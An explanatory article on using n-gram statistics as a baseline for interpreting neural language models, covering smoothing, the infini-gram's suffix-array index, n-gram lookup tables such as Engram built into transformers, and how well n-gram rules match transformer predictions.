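# N-gram statistics as a baseline for interpreting neural language models

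## What is an n-gram model, and what does it mean to use one as a baseline?

An n-gram model predicts the next item in a text by counting what followed the same last few items in a corpus, a large body of text. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon built speech recognisers on n-gram models in the 1970s, and for decades these models were the standard way to assign a probability to a sentence. Neural networks have since replaced them in nearly every practical use.

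N-gram models are still used in research as a point of comparison. Every prediction an n-gram model makes can be traced to counts that anyone can look up, which isn't possible with a large neural network. A researcher who wants to understand a neural language model can therefore use an n-gram model as a baseline, measuring how much of the neural model's behaviour the counts reproduce and looking for a deeper explanation only of the rest. The term "n-gram baseline" covers several different practices, and the conclusions depend a good deal on how one measures "reproduce".

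A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, either a whole word or a piece of one. A common word usually has its own token, while an unusual surname is split into several. Given the tokens so far (the context), a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last of them from the n−1 before it, ignoring any earlier text. With n = 1, the model uses no context and predicts each token according to its overall frequency, which is called the unigram distribution. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one preceding token, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two.

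Most large language models today are transformers, which work quite differently from n-gram models. A transformer turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and keeps track of the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the list at the current position. A feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to score every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Nobody gives the network a table of n-gram counts, so it is an open question how far the trained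 model behaves as if it had one.

### Counting

Write C(x) for the number of times a sequence x occurs in the corpus. The n-gram estimate of the probability that token w follows a context c of n−1 tokens is

P(w | c) = C(c w) / C(c)

or in words, the share of the occurrences of c after which w came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, show the arithmetic on a corpus of three sentences:

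- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

Each sentence also gets a start marker and an end marker, so that the model can predict its first word and where it ends. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the bigram estimate P(am | I) is 2/3, and P(do | I) is 1/3. "Sam" and the end of the sentence each follow "am" once, so each has a probability of 1/2. The trigram estimates are more specific but are based on fewer examples. "Sam I" occurs only once, followed by "am", so P(am | Sam I) is 1. When "I" opens the sentence, the trigram estimate for "am" is 1/2.

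The probability of a sentence is the product of the model's probabilities for each successive word and for stopping at the end. The bigram model gives "I am Sam" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, where the last factor is for stopping after "Sam". It gives "I am" a higher probability, 2/9, even though that sentence is not in the corpus. Even a table of counts can therefore generalise a little, by combining pieces of different sentences.

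The method predates computers that could make much use of it. In 1913, the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon used similar statistics to generate English by hand. He opened a book at random and copied a letter, turned to another page and read until that letter came up, copied the letter after it, and so on. Letters drawn with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Trigram statistics for letters gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT", and bigram statistics for words gave "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Shannon noticed that the samples hold together over about twice the range used to make them, so fluency is a poor guide to how much context a predictor uses.

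### When the counts run out

Increasing n is the obvious way to improve the model, but it soon fails for lack of data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵ sequences of five tokens, about 3 × 10²³. Researchers have indexed corpora of 5 trillion tokens; even if every five-token sequence in such a corpus were different, it would contain fewer than one in 60 billion of the possible sequences. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but sensible ones are missing too.

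Shakespeare's works show the effect on a small scale. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in them, of which 29,066 are distinct. That vocabulary allows about 844 million word pairs, so at most about one possible pair in a thousand can occur. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in the corpus, and a 4-gram model generating text from these counts copies a line of *King John*.

The plain ratio fails in two cases. If a word never follows a context that does occur, as with "ham" after "I am" in the three-sentence corpus, it gets probability zero, and so does any text containing that sequence. If the context itself never occurs, as with "am I", the ratio is 0/0 and gives no prediction.

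Smoothing takes some probability away from sequences in the corpus and gives it to sequences that are not. The crudest version adds one to every count, and it does a lot of damage. In a corpus of 9,332 sentences from a restaurant-information system, the chance of "to" after "want" falls from 0.66 to 0.26, because each of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary now takes a share, whether or not it could sensibly follow "want". Interpolation works better. It mixes the estimates for different context lengths,

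P(w | a b) = λ₁P(w) + λ₂P(w | b) + λ₃P(w | a b)

with weights that sum to one and that the researcher sets by testing on held-out text.

Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a small amount from each count and redistributes the freed probability according to how many *different* tokens a word follows, not how often the word occurs. In the small corpus, "am" and "Sam" both occur twice. But "am" only follows "I", while "Sam" follows "am" once and opens a sentence once, so "Sam" is the better guess in an unfamiliar context. A modified version became the standard n-gram baseline around 2000 and is still in use. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), for example, uses trigram models with this smoothing.

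Backoff means dropping the earliest context tokens until the remaining sequence occurs in the corpus. The ∞-gram, a more recent variant, starts from the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Strictly, a backoff model should discount the probabilities of longer sequences to leave some probability for shorter ones. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) left out this step in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, where they worked with up to 2 trillion tokens. Their rule, called stupid backoff, uses the plain ratio of counts if the sequence occurs, and otherwise takes 0.4 times the score for a context one token shorter.

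To score "ham" after "I am", the rule backs off twice, because neither "I am ham" nor "am ham" occurs. It then uses the frequency of "ham", which is 1 in 17 tokens counting the end markers, so the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/17, or about 0.009. "Sam" and the end marker keep their full 1/2 each, and the scores over the whole vocabulary add up to about 1.11, so they are not strictly probabilities. This hardly matters for ranking candidates, and Brants and colleagues found that the quality approaches that of Kneser–Ney as the corpus grows.

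Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that text generated with backoff stays fluent, but the shorter memory makes distinctive prose more generic.

### Measuring how close two predictors are

The oldest measure compares a model's predictions with actual text. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy, and 2 raised to the cross-entropy is the perplexity. For "I am Sam" under the bigram model, the total surprisal is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, over four predictions, including the end of the sentence. The cross-entropy is therefore 0.79 bits and the perplexity is 1.73. Lower perplexity is better, and it becomes infinite if the model gives any token in the text a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Language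 Models 1.0*, a set of teaching notes, explains that a model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has a perplexity of V, so one can read perplexity as the number of sides on an equivalent fair die.

On real text, most of the benefit of context in an n-gram model comes from the previous token. Jurafsky and Martin fitted models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram model and 109 for the trigram model. Cross-entropy falls by 2.5 bits per word with one word of context and by about 0.6 more with a second. These measures are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and only if the test text was not in the training corpus.

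We can compare two predictors by their distributions over the next token, without judging which is right. The table compares the trigram estimates after "I am" with those of a hypothetical neural model.

| Next token after "I am" | Trigram counts | Neural model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| end of sentence | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| not | 0 | 0.25 |

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the sum of p(w) × log₂(p(w)/q(w)) over all tokens w. Riis describes it as the excess of cross-entropy over entropy, which is the number of extra bits per token needed to predict with q when the text follows p. If p is the trigram counts and q is the neural model, "Sam" contributes nothing and the end of the sentence contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. If the two are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the counts give "not" zero probability and the neural model does not. KL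 divergence therefore depends on the direction, and an n-gram model used as q needs smoothing.

**Variational distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, here ½ × (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it is the same whichever distribution comes first.

**Top-1 agreement** is the percentage of positions at which two predictors give the same most likely next token. Ties are common when counts are small, so the measure needs a rule for them. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) divides the number of top tokens that the two predictors share by the number of tokens that are top for either. In the example, the trigram counts tie "Sam" with the end of the sentence and the neural model favours "Sam" alone, so the score is 1/2.

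Top-1 agreement is easy to understand, but it ignores most of the information in the predicted distributions. Two predictors that assign probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) to the same two tokens disagree on the top token, even though their variational distance is only 0.02. Two that assign (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) agree on the top token but are 0.5 apart, so a high agreement rate is compatible with large differences in confidence.

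**Correlation of surprisals** uses only the probability that each model gave to the token that occurred. Suppose an n-gram model gives four tokens surprisals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits and a neural model gives them 1, 4, 3 and 6. The correlation r is 0.87. Its square, the variance explained, is 0.75, which means that a linear function of the n-gram surprisals accounts for 75% of the variance in the neural ones. Correlation does not measure whether one model's surprisals are lower overall. If the neural surprisals were 1, 2, 3 and 4, r would be 1, even though the neural model gave every token a higher probability than the n-gram model did.

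A regression with several predictors gives the same kind of figure, R². In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) use word frequency, 5-gram probability (with stupid backoff) and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context to explain up to 98% of the variance in neural log-probabilities. The 98% describes the fit to one number per position, not the share of words that counts predict. The fit depends heavily on word frequency, because any reasonable model gives common words high probabilities and rare words low ones.

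### Floor, description, control

An n-gram model's score can serve as a floor that a better model has to beat. Shannon made such a comparison in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), with a person instead of a neural network. The best guess of the next letter is right 18% of the time given only letter frequencies, and 29% given the preceding letter. His subject, who could see about 100 preceding letters, guessed right on the first attempt 80% of the time. Shannon also put the uncertainty about the next letter at 4.14 bits given letter frequencies, 3.56 given one preceding letter and roughly 3.3 given two, and estimated that it falls to about one bit given 100 letters.

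Those entropies are lower limits on the score of any predictor with that much context, so a predictor that scores lower must be using more context. A table of counts from a finite corpus sets no such limit. A neural network can beat a counted trigram model while using only the same two tokens of context, just by making better estimates for rare sequences. It can do this because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, neural models give similar representations to words that occur in similar contexts, whereas counts carry over only to identical words. Beating an n-gram baseline also doesn't make a model better for every purpose. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the neural models closest to n-gram probabilities best matched the time people spend reading each word.

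Other researchers use n-gram statistics to describe what a model outputs. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* counts a rule as a good description of a transformer's prediction when the variational distance between the rule's probabilities and the transformer's is small. A small distance doesn't show how the transformer arrived at the prediction, since two systems can compute the same probabilities in different ways.

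A description also depends on where the counts come from. Sentences generated from Shakespeare and from the *Wall Street Journal* have almost no phrases in common, even short ones. The choice seems to matter less between two large, general collections of English. Michaelov and colleagues got much the same results when they took the counts from a corpus other than the model's own training text. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* deliberately uses different corpora, scoring chatbot conversation against film and television subtitles and model-written essays against Wikipedia, to see how usual the wording is by human standards.

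An n-gram model can also serve as an experimental control. Suppose a test counts a model as knowing grammar if it gives "There are two midterms" a higher probability than "Their are two midterms". A bigram model passes because "There are" is much more common than "Their are", so a transformer's success on that item is not evidence of anything beyond counts of neighbouring words. If the n-gram model fails and the transformer passes, the result rules out only an explanation based on that n-gram model's counts, with its particular n, corpus and smoothing. An n-gram model with a longer context might still pass, as might a rule that relates two words and skips the tokens between them.

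## How much of human text can counting alone predict?

The strength of an n-gram control is limited by how much context it uses. For a long time the maximum was about five tokens, because a table of counts grows very quickly with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with the ∞-gram, which has no fixed n. On human-written text from outside its corpus, the ∞-gram gave the correct next token a probability above 0.5 47% of the time.

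### The longest match

The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus. It then sets the probability of each possible next token to the fraction of those occurrences that the token followed. The effective n is one plus the length of that ending. If the last six tokens of the context occur in the corpus but the last seven don't, the effective n is 7, and the model predicts exactly what a 7-gram model would.

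Liu and colleagues illustrate their index with the string "aabaca", which can also serve as a tiny corpus with one letter per token. Suppose the context is "cba". The corpus doesn't contain "cba", but it contains "ba" once, followed by "c". The effective n is therefore 3, and the model gives "c" a probability of 1. A bigram model would use only the final "a", which occurs four times in the corpus, followed once each by "a", "b", "c" and the end of the string, so it would give each a probability of 1/4.

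Ordinary backoff shortens the context separately for each candidate token, which is why the stupid-backoff scores after "I am" added up to more than 1. The ∞-gram shortens the context only when it does not appear in the corpus, so it uses the same suffix of the context for every candidate. The counts of the tokens that follow that suffix add up to the count of the suffix, so the probabilities sum to 1 without correction.

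But the ∞-gram assigns zero probability to many tokens, such as "b" after "cba", so Liu and colleagues report no perplexity for it on its own.

### Counting with a suffix array

Counts for every n would take too much space to store. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the 5-gram table alone would take 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead count on demand, using a suffix array. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a faster search tool for corpora of this size, credits the suffix array to Manber and Myers (1990).

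A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text. The suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in alphabetical order. Numbering the letters of "aabaca" from 0 gives:

| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 5 | a |
| 0 | aabaca |
| 1 | abaca |
| 3 | aca |
| 2 | baca |
| 4 | ca |

The array is the left-hand column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Each occurrence of a sequence begins a suffix, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Four suffixes in a row begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Only the suffix at position 2 begins with "ba", and the letter after "ba" is "c".

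To count a sequence, a program therefore needs only the first and last rows of its block. It finds each by binary search, checking the middle row, discarding the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeating. With 1.4 trillion rows, each search takes about 41 steps. The program can also use binary search to find the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus, without trying every length, because if one ending occurs, so does every shorter one.

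The index uses 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. The index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, is about 10 terabytes and took one machine two days to build. Counting a sequence takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has two tokens or a thousand, and a full ∞-gram prediction takes less than 200 milliseconds. The indexes for RedPajama and three other corpora cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

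Every row also points to a place in the corpus, so a researcher can read the documents behind any prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how the tool OLMoTrace uses these pointers to match passages of a model's output to identical passages in its training text.

### Which tokens the counts get right

Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram on the Pile, a public collection of text in 22 parts, including Wikipedia, patents, computer code, emails and chat logs. They indexed 360 billion tokens of its training set and tested on 50 documents from each part of the held-out validation set, each cut to 1,024 tokens. They counted a prediction as correct if the ∞-gram gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5, which is slightly stricter than requiring it to rank first. Because each part contributes about equally, the 47% is an average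 over very different kinds of text, and ordinary English prose might score higher or lower.

A 5-gram model built from the same corpus reached 29% accuracy. Over 90% of the test tokens had an effective n of at least 5, and the median was 7, so the 5-gram model usually discarded context that had a match in the corpus. Accuracy rises with the length of the match and exceeds 75% where the effective n is 16 or more.

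The model also does well where the corpus shows only one continuation, which is the case for more than half of all tokens. It predicts 75% of these tokens correctly, which accounts for at least 37 points of its 47% overall accuracy. Where the corpus shows several continuations, it therefore predicts at most about one token in five correctly. The single continuation often comes from a single document, but this seems to do little harm, since Liu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depends on how many times the matched ending occurs.

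The ∞-gram is good at completing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", and common phrases, such as "born in". After "educated at Tr" it correctly continues with "inity College". It is much worse at predicting the first token of a name, which in this example depends on which college the person attended. The relevant clue may be several sentences back, and the longest match rarely reaches it.

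This weakness doesn't extend to every test of facts. Liu and colleagues also mention evidence that the ∞-gram far outperforms Llama-2 70B, a large neural model from 2023, on LAMA, a benchmark of factual recall. This may be because LAMA asks for the missing word in a short statement, and a corpus of this size often contains the statement in nearly the same words.

### When prediction turns into lookup

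All of these figures depend on keeping copies of the test documents out of the corpus. Suppose a test document is a news story and the corpus contains the same story from another website. After the first few words, the longest match will be in the copy, and the ∞-gram will predict the rest almost perfectly.

Duplicated text affects a 5-gram model less, because the model pools everything that followed the last four tokens, and one extra copy barely changes the counts for common sequences. In the ∞-gram, a single copy determines the prediction because it supplies the longest match. A neural network can also memorise a duplicate, but it has to fit what it learns into a fixed number of parameters, whereas the ∞-gram's index stores every word.

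Decontamination is the removal of such copies. Liu and colleagues discarded a training document if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the test data. This removed 0.6% of the documents in the Pile's training set, including 5.3% of those from GitHub, where people copy code freely, and 2% of the Enron emails.

An 80% threshold still leaves a lot of copied text in the corpus. If a web page reprints a 300-token test document in full among 3,000 tokens of other material, only about 9% of the page's sequences overlap with the test data, and the page stays in. A stricter filter would also remove ordinary repetition, because people quote each other, repeat boilerplate and paste in licences. Liu and colleagues note that a sentence found in both the corpus and the test data could be contamination or a quotation of the kind that a predictor would meet in real use. The 47% therefore includes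 some prediction by copying, and how much is acceptable depends on what the baseline is for. For a control, it is arguably right to leave the copying in, provided that the neural model's training data also included the copied text.

Using text written after the corpus was collected avoids most of the problem. Liu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, though only for mixtures of the ∞-gram with a neural model.

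### Mixing counts with a neural model

The mixture is a weighted average of the two predictions,

P(w | context) = λ P∞(w | context) + (1 − λ) P_neural(w | context)

with one weight λ for positions where the corpus shows a single continuation and another for the rest. Liu and colleagues chose both on validation data. They measure improvement as the share of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1 that the mixture closes.

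The largest gain, 73%, came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained only on permissively licensed text and tested on the Enron emails. Its perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85. For Llama-2 70B on the whole Pile, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 4.20, a gain of 12%, or to 3.95 (19%) when the counts also covered RedPajama. GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile itself, yet counts from the Pile still improved it by 12%. It had evidently not retained everything in its training text that helps predict new text.

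The two predictors must be making different errors, because averaging in a second predictor that fails on the same tokens would help little. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neural model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and the ∞-gram gives them 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the mixture gives them 0.81 and 0.109, so the first surprisal rises by 0.15 bits and the second falls by 3.4. Mixing at this weight can never raise a token's surprisal by more than 0.15 bits, so the ∞-gram can be wrong most of the time and still help if it is sometimes right where the neural model gives the correct token a very low probability. Among the tokens to which Llama-2 70B gave the lowest probabilities, the ∞-gram was right more than 20% of the time, and up to half the time where the corpus showed only one continuation.

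Perplexity can therefore fall a lot even if counts are decisive at only a few positions. The gains were also smaller on new text. Mixing improved Llama-2 13B by 0 to 6% on the 2023 Wikipedia articles, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile with the same two corpora. Wikipedia is only one part of the Pile, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that near-copies account for some of the 23%. Setting each token's weight by the length and frequency of the match raised the gains on the new articles to between 3 and 20%.

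The mixture had lower perplexity but didn't generate better text. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text that followed went off topic.

### Putting the table inside the network

More recent work gives the network access to an n-gram table during training, so that later layers can use or override the table's output. If the network then needs less computation to reach the same score, a lookup can presumably replace part of its usual work.

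In *THE COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) do this with real counts. Their method, COUNT, stores the most frequent continuations of each common n-gram of up to six tokens, along with their stupid backoff scores. A language model already has a vector for each token that it uses to score that token as a possible output. For each of six context lengths, COUNT adds up the vectors of the eight most likely continuations, weighted by their scores. It then averages the six sums and adds the result to the current token's embedding before the first layer. In the three-sentence corpus about Sam, the context "I am" would contribute half the vector for "Sam" and half the vector for the end marker.

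None of this adds parameters to train. The table takes up to 797 gigabytes, but it sits in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than memory on a graphics processor. Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with and without the table. A standard transformer needed 46 to 89% more computation to match COUNT's loss on general text. It needed 6 to 56% more to match COUNT's loss on the answers to benchmark tasks, so the counts help more with predicting text than with solving problems.

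Adding the counts at the input also worked better than mixing them in at the output, where the network can't correct a bad prediction. Because the table is separate from the network, a user can change it without retraining. Giving a quarter of the weight to counts from mathematical, medical or legal text lowered the loss on tasks in each of those fields, although the accuracy results on medical tasks were mixed.

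COUNT saves the network some work, but it also supplies statistics from over a hundred times as much text as the network trained on. The largest model trained on at most about 51 billion tokens, while the table summarises a corpus of about 6 trillion. The 46 to 89% may therefore not be the share of a transformer's work that goes into learning n-grams. A table counted from the training tokens alone would separate the two effects.

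*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram, which looks up short token sequences as an n-gram model does, but retrieves vectors learned during training instead of counts. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalisation, and converts each sequence into row numbers in a table of vectors. It does this with hash functions, fixed formulas that map any sequence to a number. Unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the retrieved vectors. A gate then compares the result with the network's current state and scales it by a number between 0 and 1, so that a vector that doesn't fit the wider context can have little effect.

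Cheng and colleagues compared two models of 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward step consists of many alternative networks ("experts") and only a few run for each token. In one model, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts. That model had a lower validation loss (1.622 versus 1.634) and scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (60.4 versus 57.4), and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (55.9 versus 50.9). It scored only 0.2 points higher on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects. In smaller models, loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token, and larger shares raised it again.

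Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improves because the table saves the early layers from assembling familiar phrases. They reproduce an example from 2024 in which a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model represents the last word as a country in its first layers, as part of a royal title by the fourth and fifth, and as Diana herself only in the sixth. A lookup could supply much of that at once. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a table. But they compared the layers on the last tokens of names, where a phrase table is likely to help most.

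When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's table in the trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions, against 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This seems at odds with the ∞-gram's poor predictions of the first token of a factual answer. A possible explanation is that Engram supplies a vector for the name in the question, and later layers use the vector to find the answer. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because the model was never trained to work without the table. The gate tended to open at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", which the ∞-gram also predicts well. However, each token has eight gates, and Cheng and colleagues showed only those that best fitted this pattern.

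DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in lookup tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens in these tables.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports more modest results from a similar table, which the Qwen team adopted. Adding a table to an existing network lowered the loss and improved most benchmarks. When the table had to replace experts, as in DeepSeek's comparison, the loss still fell slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but the benchmarks showed no clear gain. The team also tried the table at different depths, and it lowered the loss from 1.585 to 1.541 at both layer 2 and layer 25. If the benefit came mainly from relieving the early layers, a table placed after them should help much less. Cheng and colleagues had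 found that pattern in a 12-layer model, where layer 2 was the best position, so the explanation may hold for some networks and not others.

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports that a hashed n-gram table failed to help the two models trained with it. Both models learned to close the table's gates, and deleting all 1.77 billion table parameters from the larger one changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits) per token. Most layers in these models already blend each token with the three before it, so the models may have been able to reproduce what the table offered with little computation. The result is harder to generalise because a fault in the training set-up meant that the intended optimiser never ran.

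A gain from adding a table doesn't prove that the stored n-gram information caused it either. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) adapted the module to a model that generates images piece by piece, and tested a control table of fixed random noise. Most of the effect came from the extra gated pathway through the network, and the table's learned contents added only a little.

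## How often does a transformer's prediction match an n-gram rule?

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (NeurIPS 2024), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind measured how often a transformer's most likely next token was also the most likely one under an n-gram rule. The two matched 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

Nguyen reached the 79% agreement by choosing a rule separately for each token, after comparing the transformer's prediction with those of several hundred rules. A single rule fixed in advance agreed with the transformer on only 56.7% of tokens in the stories and 43.9% in Wikipedia.

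### Keep, drop or replace

An ordinary n-gram model uses the last few tokens exactly as they stand. Nguyen's rules can keep a token of the context (written +), drop it (−), or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token (∗). Applying a rule to a context gives a search pattern s, and the rule's probability for the next token t is

P(t | s) = C(s t) / C(s ∗)

which is the share of the pattern's matches in the training data that t follows. If the rule keeps every token, this is the plain n-gram estimate.

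Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and only three words ever come next. With invented counts, three of the possible rules give:

| Rule | Pattern | Matches | slept | barked | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | the tired dog | 10 | 8 (0.8) | 0 (0) | 2 (0.2) |
| + − + | the dog | 1,000 | 100 (0.1) | 500 (0.5) | 400 (0.4) |
| + ∗ + | the (any token) dog | 200 | 60 (0.3) | 80 (0.4) | 60 (0.3) |

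Dropping "tired" makes the rule look for "the" directly followed by "dog". Replacing it with a wildcard keeps the gap, so the matches include "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" as well as the ten cases of "the tired dog". The three operations loosely imitate attention, in which a transformer may attend to a token, ignore it, or treat it as interchangeable with similar tokens. The wildcard is a crude version of the third.

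Now suppose the transformer gives "slept" 0.5, "barked" 0.2 and "ran" 0.3. Its variational distance is 0.3 from the rule that keeps everything, 0.4 from the rule that drops "tired" and 0.2 from the wildcard rule. The wildcard rule is the closest, which makes it what Nguyen calls the optimal rule. But its most likely word is "barked" and the transformer's is "slept", so this position would count as a disagreement, even though "slept" is also the most likely word under the rule that keeps all three words. The reported agreement is thus lower than the share of positions at which at least one rule has the same top token as the transformer.

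### The agreement figures

Nguyen trained two transformers. One had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, about 480 million tokens of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Nguyen counted n-grams in the same text used for training. The test text was 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens, and ten held-out Wikipedia sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The n-gram rules could use at most seven tokens of context, while the transformers could use all the earlier text from the same story or article that fit in their 2,048-token input.

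The 79% and 68% come from choosing the rule with the smallest L∞ distance, which is the largest error on any single token. Choosing by variational distance gives 78.0% and 65.0%. The table also shows the variational-distance results for smaller sets of rules, all with up to seven tokens of context. The distances are averages over all tested tokens.

| Rules available at each token | Number of rules | Agreement, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia | Distance, TinyStories | Distance, Wikipedia |
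|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, fixed in advance | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% | 0.466 | 0.600 |
| Any ending of the context | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% | 0.381 | 0.483 |
| Keep or drop each token | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Keep, drop or wildcard | several hundred | 78.0% | 65.0% | 0.274 | 0.388 |

Agreement is lower on Wikipedia, as one would expect from more varied text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on TinyStories agreed with its closest rules about as often as a small one did, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Nguyen finds the Wikipedia score surprisingly high and suggests that the larger training set helps, since more of the patterns then have matches in the data.

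### What choosing in hindsight adds

The backoff rule in the table works like an ∞-gram limited to seven context tokens. The ending it matches is always one of the eight allowed in the next row, including the empty ending, which gives plain token frequency. The only difference in the second row is therefore that the researcher sees the transformer's answer before choosing how much context to use. This raises agreement by about nine points on both datasets.

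Some of those nine points may be legitimate. The longest match is often a poor choice because it may have occurred only once or twice, and the transformer may have learned to rely on a shorter ending that occurs more often. A model with Kneser–Ney smoothing might recover part of the gain without using the transformer's answer, but Nguyen left such models out for simplicity. The 56.7% is therefore the score of one crude fixed rule, and a better one could well score higher.

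The effect of longer contexts is ambiguous in the same way. On Wikipedia, backoff agrees with the transformer 43.9% of the time with either four or seven tokens of context, while agreement for the full rule set rises from 54.4% to 65.0%. This rise may occur because the transformer responds to patterns with gaps, which backoff can't express. It may also occur because the number of rules grows from 34 to several hundred, which makes it more likely that one of them is close to the transformer's prediction by chance.

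In the dog example, a second neural model might give "slept" 0.1, "barked" 0.5 and "ran" 0.4. Its most likely word differs from the first model's, but the rule that drops "tired" reproduces its prediction exactly. Three rules are enough to describe both models fairly well, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence about how that model uses its context.

Nguyen calls the rules' 78% agreement with the transformer on TinyStories "perhaps" remarkable, compared with the 69.6% of the time that the transformer's top choice was the actual next token. But accuracy on real text isn't a useful measure of how much agreement to expect by chance, because real text is partly unpredictable, while a model's top choice is a fixed function of the context. Two copies of the same transformer would agree with each other 100% of the time, even though each would be right only 69.6% of the time.

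### How much the distance control rules out

Nguyen acknowledges that a large enough set of rules can match anything, and gives an extreme example in which every token in the vocabulary has its own rule. Each rule gives its token a probability of 1 regardless of context. The rule closest to a model's prediction is always the one for the token the model gives the highest probability, so top-1 agreement is 100%.

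Rules that put all their probability on one token would fit badly wherever the model is uncertain. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the nearest such rule is 0.5 away in variational distance, and if it splits evenly among ten, 0.9. Nguyen therefore also reports the average variational distance between the model's predictions and the closest rule. As the context available to the rules grows from one token to seven, this distance falls from 0.738 to 0.274 on TinyStories and from 0.768 to 0.388 on Wikipedia. Nguyen argues that rules which matched only the top token would not get so close, so the richer rule sets must better approximate the whole distribution.

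This answers only part of the worry, because the distances also depend on choosing the rule in hindsight. Each larger rule set contains all the rules in the smaller ones, so the distance to the closest rule can't rise as the set grows, whatever predictor one is fitting. The distance would fall steadily for the transformer, and to some extent for almost any other predictor.

The final average distance of 0.274 is also only modestly better than that of a rule set with one rule per token, each giving its token probability 1. The distance between a prediction and such a rule is 1 minus the model's probability for that token. If the TinyStories model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, it gives its most likely token an average probability of about 0.70, so the average distance would be roughly 0.30. On Wikipedia, where the model's accuracy is 54.9%, the same estimate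 gives roughly 0.45, compared with 0.388 for the n-gram rules. However, there are only several hundred n-gram rules, compared with 33,000 single-token rules, and their predictions must all come from the context and the training data.

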